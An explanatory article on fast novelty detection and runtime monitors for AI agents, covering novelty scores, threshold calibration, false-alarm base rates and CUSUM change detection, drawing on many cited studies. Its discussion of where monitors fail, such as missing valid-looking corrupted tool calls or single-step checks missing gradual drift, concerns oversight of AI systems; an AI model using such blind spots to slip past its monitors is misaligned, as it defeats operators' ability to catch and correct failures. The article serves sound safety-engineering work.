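# Fast novelty detection and runtime monitors for AI agents under distribution shift

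## What a runtime monitor does and the terms it needs

A runtime monitor watches a system during operation and can raise an alarm, pause the system or switch it to a safer behaviour. Engineers fit monitors to robots, road vehicles, aircraft and now AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, calling tools such as search engines, databases or payment services. Developers cannot test an agent on every situation it will meet. Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that monitoring is needed for failures no one can predict, because constraints can only be written for predictable ones.

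Dubey (2026) notes in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* that having a second language model judge every step costs more than running the agent itself. A crude check can be much faster. The one in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) took a median of 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds of language-model time. Many designs therefore combine a fast stage, which runs a simple check on everything, with a slow stage, which carefully reviews whatever the fast stage passes on. A chain of such stages is called a cascade. The fast stage often checks only whether the present input or behaviour resembles what came before, and researchers disagree about whether that is the right test.

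### Signal, score, threshold, response

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) flew a small drone whose task was to land on a red box. Around the box lay a bicycle tyre, a football, a drill and other clutter irrelevant to landing. In one trial, another drone was already on the box.

Their monitor had the four parts that any monitor has. The signal is what the monitor reads, in this case images from a downward-facing camera. Software turned each image into short descriptions of the visible objects and their locations, and a small language model turned the descriptions into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar scenes close together. The score is a single number computed from the signal, in this case a measure of how much the scene differed from those the team had recorded on ordinary flights over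 the same clutter. A score that rises as an input or behaviour looks less like past ones is a novelty score, and with its sign reversed it is a familiarity score. The threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. In companion tests on written scenes, the team set it at the 95th percentile of the scores for ordinary scenes, so roughly one ordinary scene in twenty scores above it.

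The response is what the system does after an alarm. The drone kept to a path from which it could still switch to its fallbacks, or safe behaviours, while a larger language model analysed the scene. It diverted to a blue box when the red one was occupied, and hovered in a holding zone when both were.

The same parts appear in software agents. In Dubey's monitor, the signal is a stream of measurements from each step: a numerical summary of the text, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and a record of the action taken. The score measures how badly the latest steps match a forecast learned from healthy runs. The response is to roll a flagged run back to the last step where the agent gathered facts and rerun it from there. An episode is one complete run on a task. If something goes wrong at step 12 and the alarm comes at step 15, the detection delay is three steps.

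A monitor can use a system's input, its output, or its internal representation of the situation. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, makes this distinction in guidance that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) summarises. For language models, the usual tool for monitoring the internal representation is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical states. A company that rents its model through an outside provider's interface normally can't access those states, so it has to rely on inputs and outputs.

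Responses vary just as much. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists warning, pause, rollback and shutdown. According to Partnership on AI's September 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, how strong the controls should be depends on the stakes, whether anyone can undo the action, and what tools and memory the agent has. *AgentTether* (2026) builds some of these factors into its threshold. Its monitor scores how far each action departs from the agent's current goal, and is most sensitive to destructive actions and least sensitive to information-gathering. It has a language model confirm the high-risk alarms.

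### Novelty, anomaly, failure and harm

Writers on monitoring use these four words loosely, sometimes interchangeably. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) uses cats to distinguish some of them. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, because a different process produced it; a rare breed of cat is an outlier; and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty, because what counts as normal has grown. The methods for detecting all three are essentially the same, so the paper then drops the distinction. The differences still matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to halt an agent, and each of the four things can occur without the others.

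A novel input, or out-of-distribution input, is one unlike those the developers used to build the system or the monitor. When Sinha and colleagues put a keyboard on the ground among the other clutter, the fast check raised an alarm, because no keyboard appeared in its records. Nothing was wrong. The slow stage let the drone land as planned. (They call this an "inconsequential anomaly"; in the narrower usage here it is only novel, since clutter was normal at that site.)

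An anomaly is a departure from the normal pattern, and it need not contain anything new. Ruff and colleagues point out that a sequence can be abnormal as a whole even when every item in it is ordinary. For example, an agent might send the same search query six times because a server keeps timing out, then get its answer on the seventh try. The repetition is unusual, even though each step is familiar and the task succeeds.

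A failure is a case where the system does its job wrongly. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* reports a test that corrupted 374 tool calls but kept each one valid in form, so they executed normally. The first layer of the paper's monitor raised an alarm on 3.2% of these runs and on 3.5% of the same tasks without corruption, so it did not detect the corruption.

Harm is damage to someone or something, and it can occur even when a system works correctly. For example, a fraudster might persuade a user to ask an agent to pay an invoice. The request is routine and the agent pays it correctly, so the input, behaviour and execution are all normal, but the user still loses the money. Sinha and colleagues describe a related case in which an aircraft is rightly confident that it can land on a rooftop, but the building is on fire. The landing would be technically successful, although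 the scene, unlike the invoice request, looks unusual.

Most fast checks measure novelty or anomaly, but operators care about failure and harm. Using these checks to predict failure or harm relies on an empirical assumption. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) describe detecting unfamiliar inputs as a proxy for detecting errors, which assumes that a network performs well on inputs like its training data and poorly on others. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, accordingly distinguish three kinds of monitor, which check the operating conditions that engineers specified, resemblance to the training data, or signs that the model itself is going wrong.

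Novelty is also a matter of degree. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in steps, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Someone has to choose the step at which the photographs count as out-of-distribution.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a system or monitor and the data it receives in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines a shift as any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y), which is how often each combination of an agent's input X and the correct outcome Y occurs. The standard kinds of shift differ in which part of this distribution changes. A customer-service agent that handles refund requests can encounter all of them.

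In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relation between input and correct outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, the company opens in Brazil and requests start arriving in Portuguese. The text looks new, but the right decision for any given request is the same as before.

**Prior probability shift**, or label shift, changes how often each outcome occurs, P(Y), while the inputs associated with each outcome look the same as before. For example, the share of fraudulent requests might rise from 1% to 10% after the holidays, though no single request looks unfamiliar.

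**Concept shift** changes P(Y|X), the relation between the input and the correct output. If the company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, an email that deserved a refund last week can deserve a refusal today, even if the wording is identical.

A check that compares single inputs with past ones can find evidence of a shift only in the Portuguese case, which is probably the least dangerous of the three if the language model reads Portuguese well. Even monitoring whole batches of inputs can leave the type of shift ambiguous. Under the assumptions in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), covariate shift and prior probability shift cannot be told apart from data alone.

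### Error rates and what they hide

The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of bad cases that trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that trigger one. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

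A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. Dubey's monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745 on AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project. But with its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it detected 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would have caught.

A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per step or per episode. Suppose a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step and a healthy episode lasts 200 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the episode is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Real steps are not independent, since a run that looks odd at step 40 probably still looks odd at step 41. This dependence concentrates the alarms in fewer episodes and usually lowers the episode rate, which cannot exceed 20% under any pattern of dependence. If the steps are independent,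 keeping the episode rate to 5% requires a per-step rate of about one in 3,900.

Calibration means setting a threshold so that a monitor's error rates match the stated ones. Designers can calibrate directly on whole episodes. Dubey records the highest score in each healthy validation episode and sets the threshold from those maxima. *Learn then Bet* (2026) also uses the complete run as the unit for controlling false alarms, although its monitor can use only the steps completed so far.

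The second calculation shows that when bad episodes are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose 10 episodes in 10,000 are bad, and a monitor detects 90% of bad episodes with a false-alarm rate of 1% per healthy episode. It raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones from the 9,990 healthy episodes, so only about 8% of its alarms (9 in 109) are real. The table varies the assumptions one at a time.

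| Change, per 10,000 episodes | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: 10 bad, 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Perfect detection | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 100 bad episodes | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| False-alarm rate of 18%, as in the 200-step case | 9 | 1,810 | 0.5% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold greatly improves the result, while perfect detection hardly helps. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) likewise concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. The row with 100 bad episodes shows a prior probability shift, in which the monitor's error rates stay the same but the share of alarms that are correct changes.

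When most runs on a benchmark fail, most of a monitor's alarms can be real even if it is poor at telling failures from successes. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a monitor of coding agents at two thresholds. The strict threshold, which the paper recommends for automatic resets, caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms. The looser one, which it recommends for alerting a person, caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were real. But a fuller version of the rule had a lift of only 1.02 on the same dataset. Lift normally means the share of alarms that are real divided by the share of all runs that fail, so by that definition flagged runs failed barely more often than runs picked at random.

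How many false alarms a system can tolerate depends on how it responds to an alarm. The drone makes about ten observations per second, so a false-alarm rate of 5% per observation would mean an alarm about every two seconds if observations were independent. The drone can tolerate some of these alarms because they mostly just slow it down a little, but an agent that shuts down on every alarm could not.

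### Where the idea came from

In the 1950s, the physiologist E. N. Sokolov studied the orienting response, in which an animal turns its attention to an unfamiliar stimulus and reacts less as the stimulus repeats. Industrial process control contributed the alarm limit on a measured quantity and the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up small deviations until their total crosses a limit. Dubey's monitor still uses CUSUM. In machine learning, Moya and Hush introduced the term "one-class classification" in 1996 for fitting a classifier to examples of only one class. The method suited helicopter gearboxes and nuclear plants, which have many records of normal operation but few of catastrophes. A one-class monitor for an agent is likewise fitted only on normal runs.

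### Four views of what to look for

Researchers hold four views on what a fast check should look for. Some want it to stop the agent on inputs unlike those recorded as normal, because nobody can list every danger in advance. Others want it to watch behaviour over many steps, because each step in a loop or gradual drift can look fine on its own. A third group trains detectors, often activation probes, on known harms, which requires labelled examples. A fourth doesn't trust learned scores to decide what the agent may do, and relies on fixed rules and slow review. *Sentry* (2026), for example, gives a language model the agent's recent steps and a list of failure types and asks it whether to intervene.

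The disagreement is about several questions of fact. One is which monitors detect drift early enough to contain it, which *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists as an open question. Another is whether familiarity scores measure novelty or just incidental differences in wording or lighting. If they do measure novelty, the next question is whether novelty predicts failure often enough to justify the false alarms. The others are whether thresholds set at calibration still hold after the environment changes, and what the layered monitors that several AI laboratories already run on their own agents have caught.

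## The case for stopping on unfamiliar inputs

An engineer who wants an air taxi to land safely on rooftops can train one detector for ice and another for people, but if nobody thought of birds, a flock will go undetected. Sinha and colleagues argue that however many hazards engineers cover, some unforeseen kind of failure will remain. Normal operation is much easier to describe, since a working system records more of it every day. On this view, the fast check should compare each input with that record and stop the agent when nothing in the record is similar.

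The best argument for stopping an agent on unfamiliar inputs is that nobody has good evidence it will handle them. Developers trust an agent because it worked in tests and in earlier runs. Those results support using it again in similar conditions, but they are weak evidence of how it will behave in other conditions. An operator can stop the agent because the test results don't cover the case, even if she thinks it may well cope. Stopping can therefore be reasonable even if most unfamiliar inputs turn out to be harmless, as long as it causes little disruption.

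Stopping on unfamiliar inputs also has two practical advantages. First, a developer can build the monitor from normal data alone. This matters because, as Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) point out in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, novel inputs are by definition unknown before a system goes into use. Second, the monitor is fast. Finding the most similar past scene takes one pass through a small model and a lookup, whereas working out what is wrong with a scene takes a long chain of reasoning. On the drone's onboard computer, a 110-million-parameter embedding model took 28 milliseconds, while step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4 over a network took almost 19 seconds. The embedding model was also better at spotting anomalies once its records covered enough ordinary objects.

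### The scores and what they cost

Most novelty scores come from research on image classifiers. A classifier turns an input x into a feature vector z, a list of numbers that summarises the input. It then turns z into logits f₁, f₂ and so on, one raw number per class. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more novel input, though many papers reverse the sign.

**Maximum softmax probability.** Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this baseline in 2017. It converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1,

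pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

and the novelty score is 1 minus the largest of them. The idea is that a classifier spreads its probability over several classes when none of them fits. The network has already computed the logits, so the score costs almost nothing.

**Energy.** Liu and colleagues suggested this alternative in 2020:

E(x) = −T log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T).

T is a scaling constant, which *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) sets to 1. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, but energy keeps it. For example, logits of (8, 4, 4) and (4, 0, 0) both give a top probability of 0.965, but their energies are −8.04 and −4.04, so the second input counts as more novel. Whether the overall level helps depends on the network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), softmax probability beat energy on one network, energy won on a second, and the largest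 logit alone beat both on a third.

**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee and colleagues brought this older statistical measure to neural networks in 2018. The developer computes the mean feature vector μᵢ of each class in the training data, and one covariance matrix S that describes how features spread around their class means. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean,

d(x) = minᵢ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μᵢ).

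The matrix S⁻¹ scales distance by the features' usual spread. If two features vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a departure of 2 from the mean adds 1 to the score for the first feature and 16 for the second. With 1,000 classes and 1,024 features, the calculation takes about two million multiplications, while a large image network uses billions.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) adds one step, scaling every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the means and the matrix. Without this step, the lengths varied so much in many networks that the detector treated novel images with short feature vectors as normal.

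**Nearest-neighbour distance.** Sun and colleagues applied this to deep networks in 2022. The monitor stores the feature vectors of normal inputs and measures the distance from a new one to the k-th closest,

d(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) averages the distances to the K closest stored vectors instead. The score does not require classes, and the vectors can come from any embedding model, so the developer does not need access to the internals of the agent's model. The computation and memory required grow with the number of stored vectors. Checking an input against 10,000 vectors of 768 numbers takes 7.7 million multiplications and about 31 megabytes of memory. With a million vectors of 1,024 numbers, it takes about a billion multiplications and 4 gigabytes, unless the developer uses an approximate search.

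**Disagreement within an ensemble.** Here the developer trains M copies of a network from different random starting points and runs them all on the same input. If copy m gives probability pₘ to some outcome and the average is p̄, the score is the variance

V(x) = (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)².

The copies tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and to disagree elsewhere. If three networks estimate the probability that a landing pad is clear, the variance of their estimates is about 0.002 when they give 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and about 0.13 when they give 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10. This option takes more computation than the others, because five copies need five times as much as one.

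**Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. A developer who trains one only on normal data expects it to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so the score is the size of the mismatch between the input x and the rebuilt version x̂,

r(x) = ‖x − x̂‖².

This requires running a second network. A version that needs less computation uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which normal feature vectors vary most, then measures how much of a new vector lies outside them. This measurement takes one or two matrix multiplications.

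### Setting the threshold from normal data

An example shows how to set a monitor's threshold without any examples of failure. Suppose the store holds two normal inputs, with embeddings a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6). An input's score is the negative of its highest cosine similarity to any embedding in the store. Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8.

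If a and b were scored against the whole store, each would match itself, with a similarity of 1 and a score of −1. The threshold would then be −1, which would flag every input that does not point in exactly the same direction as a stored one. Leaving each vector out of the store while scoring it avoids this. Then a is compared only with b, and b only with a, so both score −0.8 and the threshold is −0.8.

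Now two new inputs arrive. The vector (0, 1) has a similarity of 0 with a and 0.6 with b, so its score is −0.6. That is above the threshold of −0.8, so the monitor raises an alarm. The vector (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.6 with a and 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 with b, so its score is −0.96 and it passes. The stored vectors are about 37 degrees apart, and the monitor accepts anything within about 37 degrees of either. The first new vector is about 53 degrees from its nearest stored vector, and the second is about 16 degrees from its nearest.

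With a realistic store, the leave-one-out scores differ, and the developer picks a quantile of them. For a store of N observations, Sinha and colleagues take the smallest value that equals or exceeds at least a share α of the N scores. With 1,000 observations and α = 0.95, that is the 950th score from the bottom. Barring ties, 50 of the stored normal observations score higher, so about 5% of new normal observations should too.

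That 5% is only an estimate. If observations are independent and the environment does not change, a threshold set from 1,000 scores gives an actual false-alarm rate between roughly 4.4% and 5.8% about two times in three. With 100 scores, the range widens to roughly 3.6% to 8.3%. For a stricter target, such as the per-step rate of one in 3,900 calculated earlier, a developer needs about 3,900 normal observations before even the highest score among them can serve as the threshold.

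When scoring a video frame or a step in an agent log, the developer should leave out the whole flight or episode it came from. At ten frames per second, a frame's nearest neighbour is usually the frame just before or after it, so leaving out only the frame being scored gives very low scores and a threshold so strict that the next ordinary flight would set off alarms throughout.

The variety of examples in the store also matters more than their number. In Sinha and colleagues' written test scenes, accuracy kept rising as the store covered more kinds of ordinary object, while adding more random samples helped less and less. The choice of score made little difference in those tests.

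### How the scores rank now

For image classifiers, the choice matters a great deal. Benchmarks usually measure the share of novel inputs that a monitor misses when its threshold allows false alarms on 5% of normal inputs. (Papers call this the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate because they treat normal inputs as the positives.) Müller and Hein computed this share for 44 networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and averaged it over five sets of images intended to fall outside those classes.

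| Score | Extra work per input | Novel images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Almost none | 53.0% |
| Maximum softmax probability | Almost none | 52.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | One comparison per stored vector | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | One matrix multiplication, one comparison per class | 42.5% |
| ViM (reconstruction error of the features, combined with the logits) | One matrix multiplication | 41.9% |
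| Mahalanobis distance, features scaled to length 1 | As for Mahalanobis distance | 34.9% |

Müller and Hein's comparison, like most of its kind, leaves out ensembles because it covers scores that work on a single finished network. The two scores that need almost no extra computation missed more than half of the novel images. The best pairing of score and network used the scaled Mahalanobis distance and missed 17.7%. Individual results also varied widely around the averages. On one network, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance missed 95.5% of novel images, and scaling the features cut that to 44.5%.

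Other comparisons give less support for choosing a single best score. Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 scores to 56 versions of one network design, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. Softmax probability ranked low on average. But the interaction between score and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Several of the top scores performed best on the version with standard training, which researchers had probably used to develop them. For networks with more elaborate training, the paper recommends scores based on distances or on statistics of the features, because these performed more consistently.

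Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found a pattern in these reversals. On older convolutional networks, energy and largest-logit scores did best when novel images were close to the training classes, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the images became more different. On newer, fine-tuned vision transformers, reconstruction scores were among the best at every distance.

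This weakens the claim that the method needs no novel examples. Choosing a good score often requires some, even if computing it does not. Krumpl and colleagues tuned the settings of some scores on a sample that included novel images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict suitable scores from measurements of the trained network alone. That worked when they moved from one convolutional design to another, but on 47 ImageNet networks their shortlists of scores did about as well as random shortlists of the same size.

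*MARVEL* (2026) reports a counterexample to the table, using medical image collections in which some classes are rare. On one dataset, softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.91, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores reached 0.72 and 0.70. The gap was similar on two other datasets. The comparison isn't neutral, because the network was trained with the paper's own method, which uses softmax probability as its score. It still shows that distance scores can do much worse than softmax probability.

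### Pretrained encoders and text

A developer can also use features from a large pretrained encoder. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results for a nearest-neighbour score on features from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. This method missed 28% of novel images on average, compared with 43% for a method that uses CLIP, a model of images and text, to match images to written class names. On photographs of places, the DINOv2 method did worse, missing 43% compared with 38% for the CLIP method.

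Better encoders have not solved the problem of near misses. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's own test data that belong to none of its classes. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, labelled as an electric ray. Across eight networks and 21 scores, the best combination missed 64.4% of these images. It used DINOv3, a newer encoder with 6.7 billion parameters, and a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis-based scores came first on six of the eight networks, sometimes by only two or three percentage points.

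These images are close to a worst case, because people had already mistaken them for members of the classes. The same paper shows that the miss rate depends heavily on the test images. With the best score for each collection, one network missed 1.2% of a set of plant photographs, 16.9% of a carefully cleaned general set and 65.0% of the mislabelled images. A developer who quoted only the plant result would make the detector seem far more reliable than the mislabelled images show it to be.

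Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight models that compare images with written names. Using only the names of the normal classes, the models missed 77.8% of the images on average. Adding about 19,600 names of closely related things, generated by a language model, reduced this to 58.6%. Adding the correct names of the novel objects reduced it to 13.8%. The improvement came from listing in advance what the unfamiliar objects might be. People who hold this view argue that nobody can make such a list complete, but a partial list evidently helps.

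For text, which is what most software agents read, the choice of embedding matters more than the choice of novelty score. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) combined 33 kinds of text embedding with ten detectors and found that nearest-neighbour distance and other simple methods did as well as deep networks, including autoencoders, when the embeddings came from large language models. *TAD-Bench* (2025) found nearest-neighbour methods more robust than the alternatives across embeddings and tasks. On a set of text messages where spam was the anomaly, the average AUROC over all detectors was 0.40 with GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and 0.91 with the best language-model embedding.

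On one collection of film reviews, though, where positive reviews counted as normal and negative ones as anomalous, no embedding averaged above 0.57. The embeddings probably group reviews mainly by subject, and both kinds are about films. A monitor for an agent would have the same difficulty if a dangerous request were about the same subject as routine ones. None of the datasets in *Text-ADBench* contains agent runs, so these figures are only a rough guide to how such a monitor would perform.

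### What an alarm means

An alarm from any of these scores shows only that an input is unfamiliar, as with the keyboard under the drone. Supporters of stopping accept this and use the slow stage to determine whether the input is dangerous.

A good novelty score can be useless for detecting errors on familiar inputs. Krumpl and colleagues tested a score called GRAM, which uses statistics of a network's internal activity at many layers. It separated novel images from normal ones with an AUROC of about 0.90, but it scored 0.50, no better than chance, at separating wrong classifications of normal images from right ones. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.88 and 0.63 on the same two tasks. Softmax probability reached 0.85 at finding errors, but only 0.68 at telling novel images from normal images that the network had misclassified. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that simple probability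 scores were best at catching errors on familiar images. An operator who wants to detect both novel inputs and errors on familiar ones may need two scores, and the softmax score takes almost no extra compute.

The absence of an alarm means even less, only that something similar happened before. If the record contains failures that nobody noticed, the monitor will treat repeats of them as normal. These scores also miss loops of familiar steps because they treat each input separately.

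## The case for watching behaviour over many steps

An agent can go wrong through steps that each look ordinary. Suppose a user asks for a comparison of three suppliers. The agent opens the first supplier's website, follows a link about its parent company, reads about a merger, and forty steps later is summarising competition law. Every page resembles pages from normal runs, so a check on each input alone would find nothing unusual. Researchers who favour watching behaviour want the monitor to score the sequence of steps instead.

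The main argument for watching behaviour over many steps is statistical. One slightly odd step could easily be chance, but twenty in a row probably aren't. A monitor that judges each step separately discards the earlier evidence, while one that keeps a running total can detect a shift too small to notice in any single step.

### Adding up small deviations

The usual way to keep that total is CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Let zₜ be the monitor's score at step t, measured in standard deviations above its normal average, and suppose a fault would raise that average from 0 to δ. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the fault explains a score than normal operation does:

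log [f₁(zₜ) / f₀(zₜ)] = zₜ²/2 − (zₜ − δ)²/2 = δ(zₜ − δ/2).

Each step therefore contributes evidence in proportion to zₜ − k, where k = δ/2. This quantity averages −k in normal operation and +k after the fault, so the total drifts down until the fault occurs and then climbs.

The monitor does not know when the fault began. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, CUSUM assumes the starting point that makes the evidence strongest, which means dropping any earlier stretch whose total is negative. The resulting rule stores only one number:

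Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), with S₀ = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. Without the reset to zero, a long healthy stretch would build up a large negative total, and a fault would have to cancel it before the monitor could react.

*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook on quality control, gives an example with 15 random numbers whose average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the total is 0.14 just before the change. The next five scores are 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43, which raise the total to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, so the alarm comes on the fifth score after the change. A single-step threshold of 3 standard deviations would have missed the change, because none of the 15 scores exceeds 2.2.

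The same chapter gives the average number of steps to an alarm under both rules for monitors that detect changes in either direction.

| Shift in the average, in standard deviations | Single-step threshold of 3 | CUSUM with k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast and raises fewer false alarms. The advantage disappears for large shifts, so engineers often run both rules together. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a blog post from a maker of statistical software, puts the crossover at about 2.5 standard deviations.

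A monitor that looks only for increases raises false alarms half as often, which for this CUSUM means about once every 930 steps. That is still a lot for an agent. It is close to the false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step in the earlier example, which set off an alarm in about 18% of healthy 200-step episodes.

Operators can also make CUSUM more sensitive just after a restart by setting the total to h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 steps to 6.35, while the interval between false alarms falls only from 465 steps to 430. This setting would suit an agent that has just resumed after a repair, when the fault may still be there.

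### What a quicker alarm costs

Lowering the threshold h brings both real and false alarms sooner. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with data that shift by 0.1 standard deviations at observation 500, which is too little to see on a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it much sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

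Quickest-change theory sets a limit on how far any method can escape this trade-off. As false alarms become rare, the average delay in the worst case cannot fall below about

|log α| / D,

where α is the false-alarm rate per step and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio that each step contributes after the fault. CUSUM reaches this limit.

For a normally distributed score that shifts by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. Cutting false alarms tenfold therefore adds about log 10 / D steps to the delay, which is 4.6 steps for a shift of one standard deviation and 18 steps for a shift of half a standard deviation. Standard tables give a similar result for the larger shift. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lectures, lists thresholds for k = 0.5 that rise from 2.85 to 5.07 when the interval between false alarms goes from 100 steps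 to 1,000. After a shift of one standard deviation, the total climbs by 0.5 per step on average, so it takes about 4.4 more steps to reach the higher threshold.

A monitor that needs 18 steps to raise an alarm is too slow for an agent that finishes its task in 15. No method of adding up the same scores can avoid this delay, so a designer who needs faster alarms on short runs needs a score that shifts more when something goes wrong.

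A single-step threshold is the best choice when the goal is instead to raise an alarm on the very step where the change occurs. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that it maximises the chance of doing so. An operator would have this goal if the bad step were deleting a database.

CUSUM's optimality depends on knowing how the scores behave before and after the fault, and on the scores being independent. Agents' steps are not independent, which can make false alarms much more frequent. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM that should raise a false alarm every 200 observations raises one every 38 when half of each deviation carries over to the next observation.

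### Scoring each step against a forecast

The standard remedy is to forecast each observation from the earlier ones and apply CUSUM to the forecast errors, which should be close to independent while the system is working normally. Many agent monitors do this with a neural network as the forecaster. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) calls the principle "anomaly detection by prediction failure".

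Forecasts are especially useful for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). Such an agent learns what its actions do in one environment, but their effects may later change. If a warehouse robot has a worn wheel, for example, every position it reaches is familiar, but the same command no longer moves it as far. A model that predicts the next state from the current state and the action can detect this change. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes such a changed environment from an unfamiliar state, and notes that detectors built for changed transitions can miss unfamiliar states.

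In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) report the most careful comparison of these detectors. They tested 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander, walking robots and a video game, and introduced faults such as corrupted observations and actuators that did not carry out commands. Their own detector had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, and took 1.7 microseconds per step. Most of the measured gain came from averaging the score over the last 20 steps, which added 0.040 to the AUROC at medium fault severity. Including the agent's actions in the model added only 0.010, but it also triggered the alarm six steps earlier.

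Mittag and colleagues originally designed the detector to compare a forecast of the next state with a backward reconstruction of the previous one. The comparison brought no clear benefit, and they recommend using the forecast alone.

They also found that sequence monitors can look much better than they are. Forecast errors tend to grow during an episode even when nothing is wrong. If a test compares scores after a fault with scores from earlier in the same episode, this growth inflates the detector's measured performance. Eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find faults in runs that contained none. In an earlier test, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when the researchers compared each score with the score at the same step of a fault-free run.

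Simple statistics can also be enough. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only an episode's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data. It reportedly matches or beats more complex detectors on standard tests with about 600 times less computation.

A monitor that looks at many steps can still raise many false alarms if any single step can trigger it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) recorded how often each transition occurred in 10,000 simulated episodes of a network-defence agent facing each type of attacker. When the monitor flagged only transitions it had never seen, it flagged 15 of 1,000 new episodes against one attacker and 1 of 1,000 against another. When they raised the threshold to a probability of one in 100,000, it flagged all 1,000 against the first attacker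 and 782 against the second. Each episode had 100 steps, so nearly every one probably contained some rare but harmless transition. A monitor that kept a running total would not raise the alarm for one such step, but would for a cluster of them.

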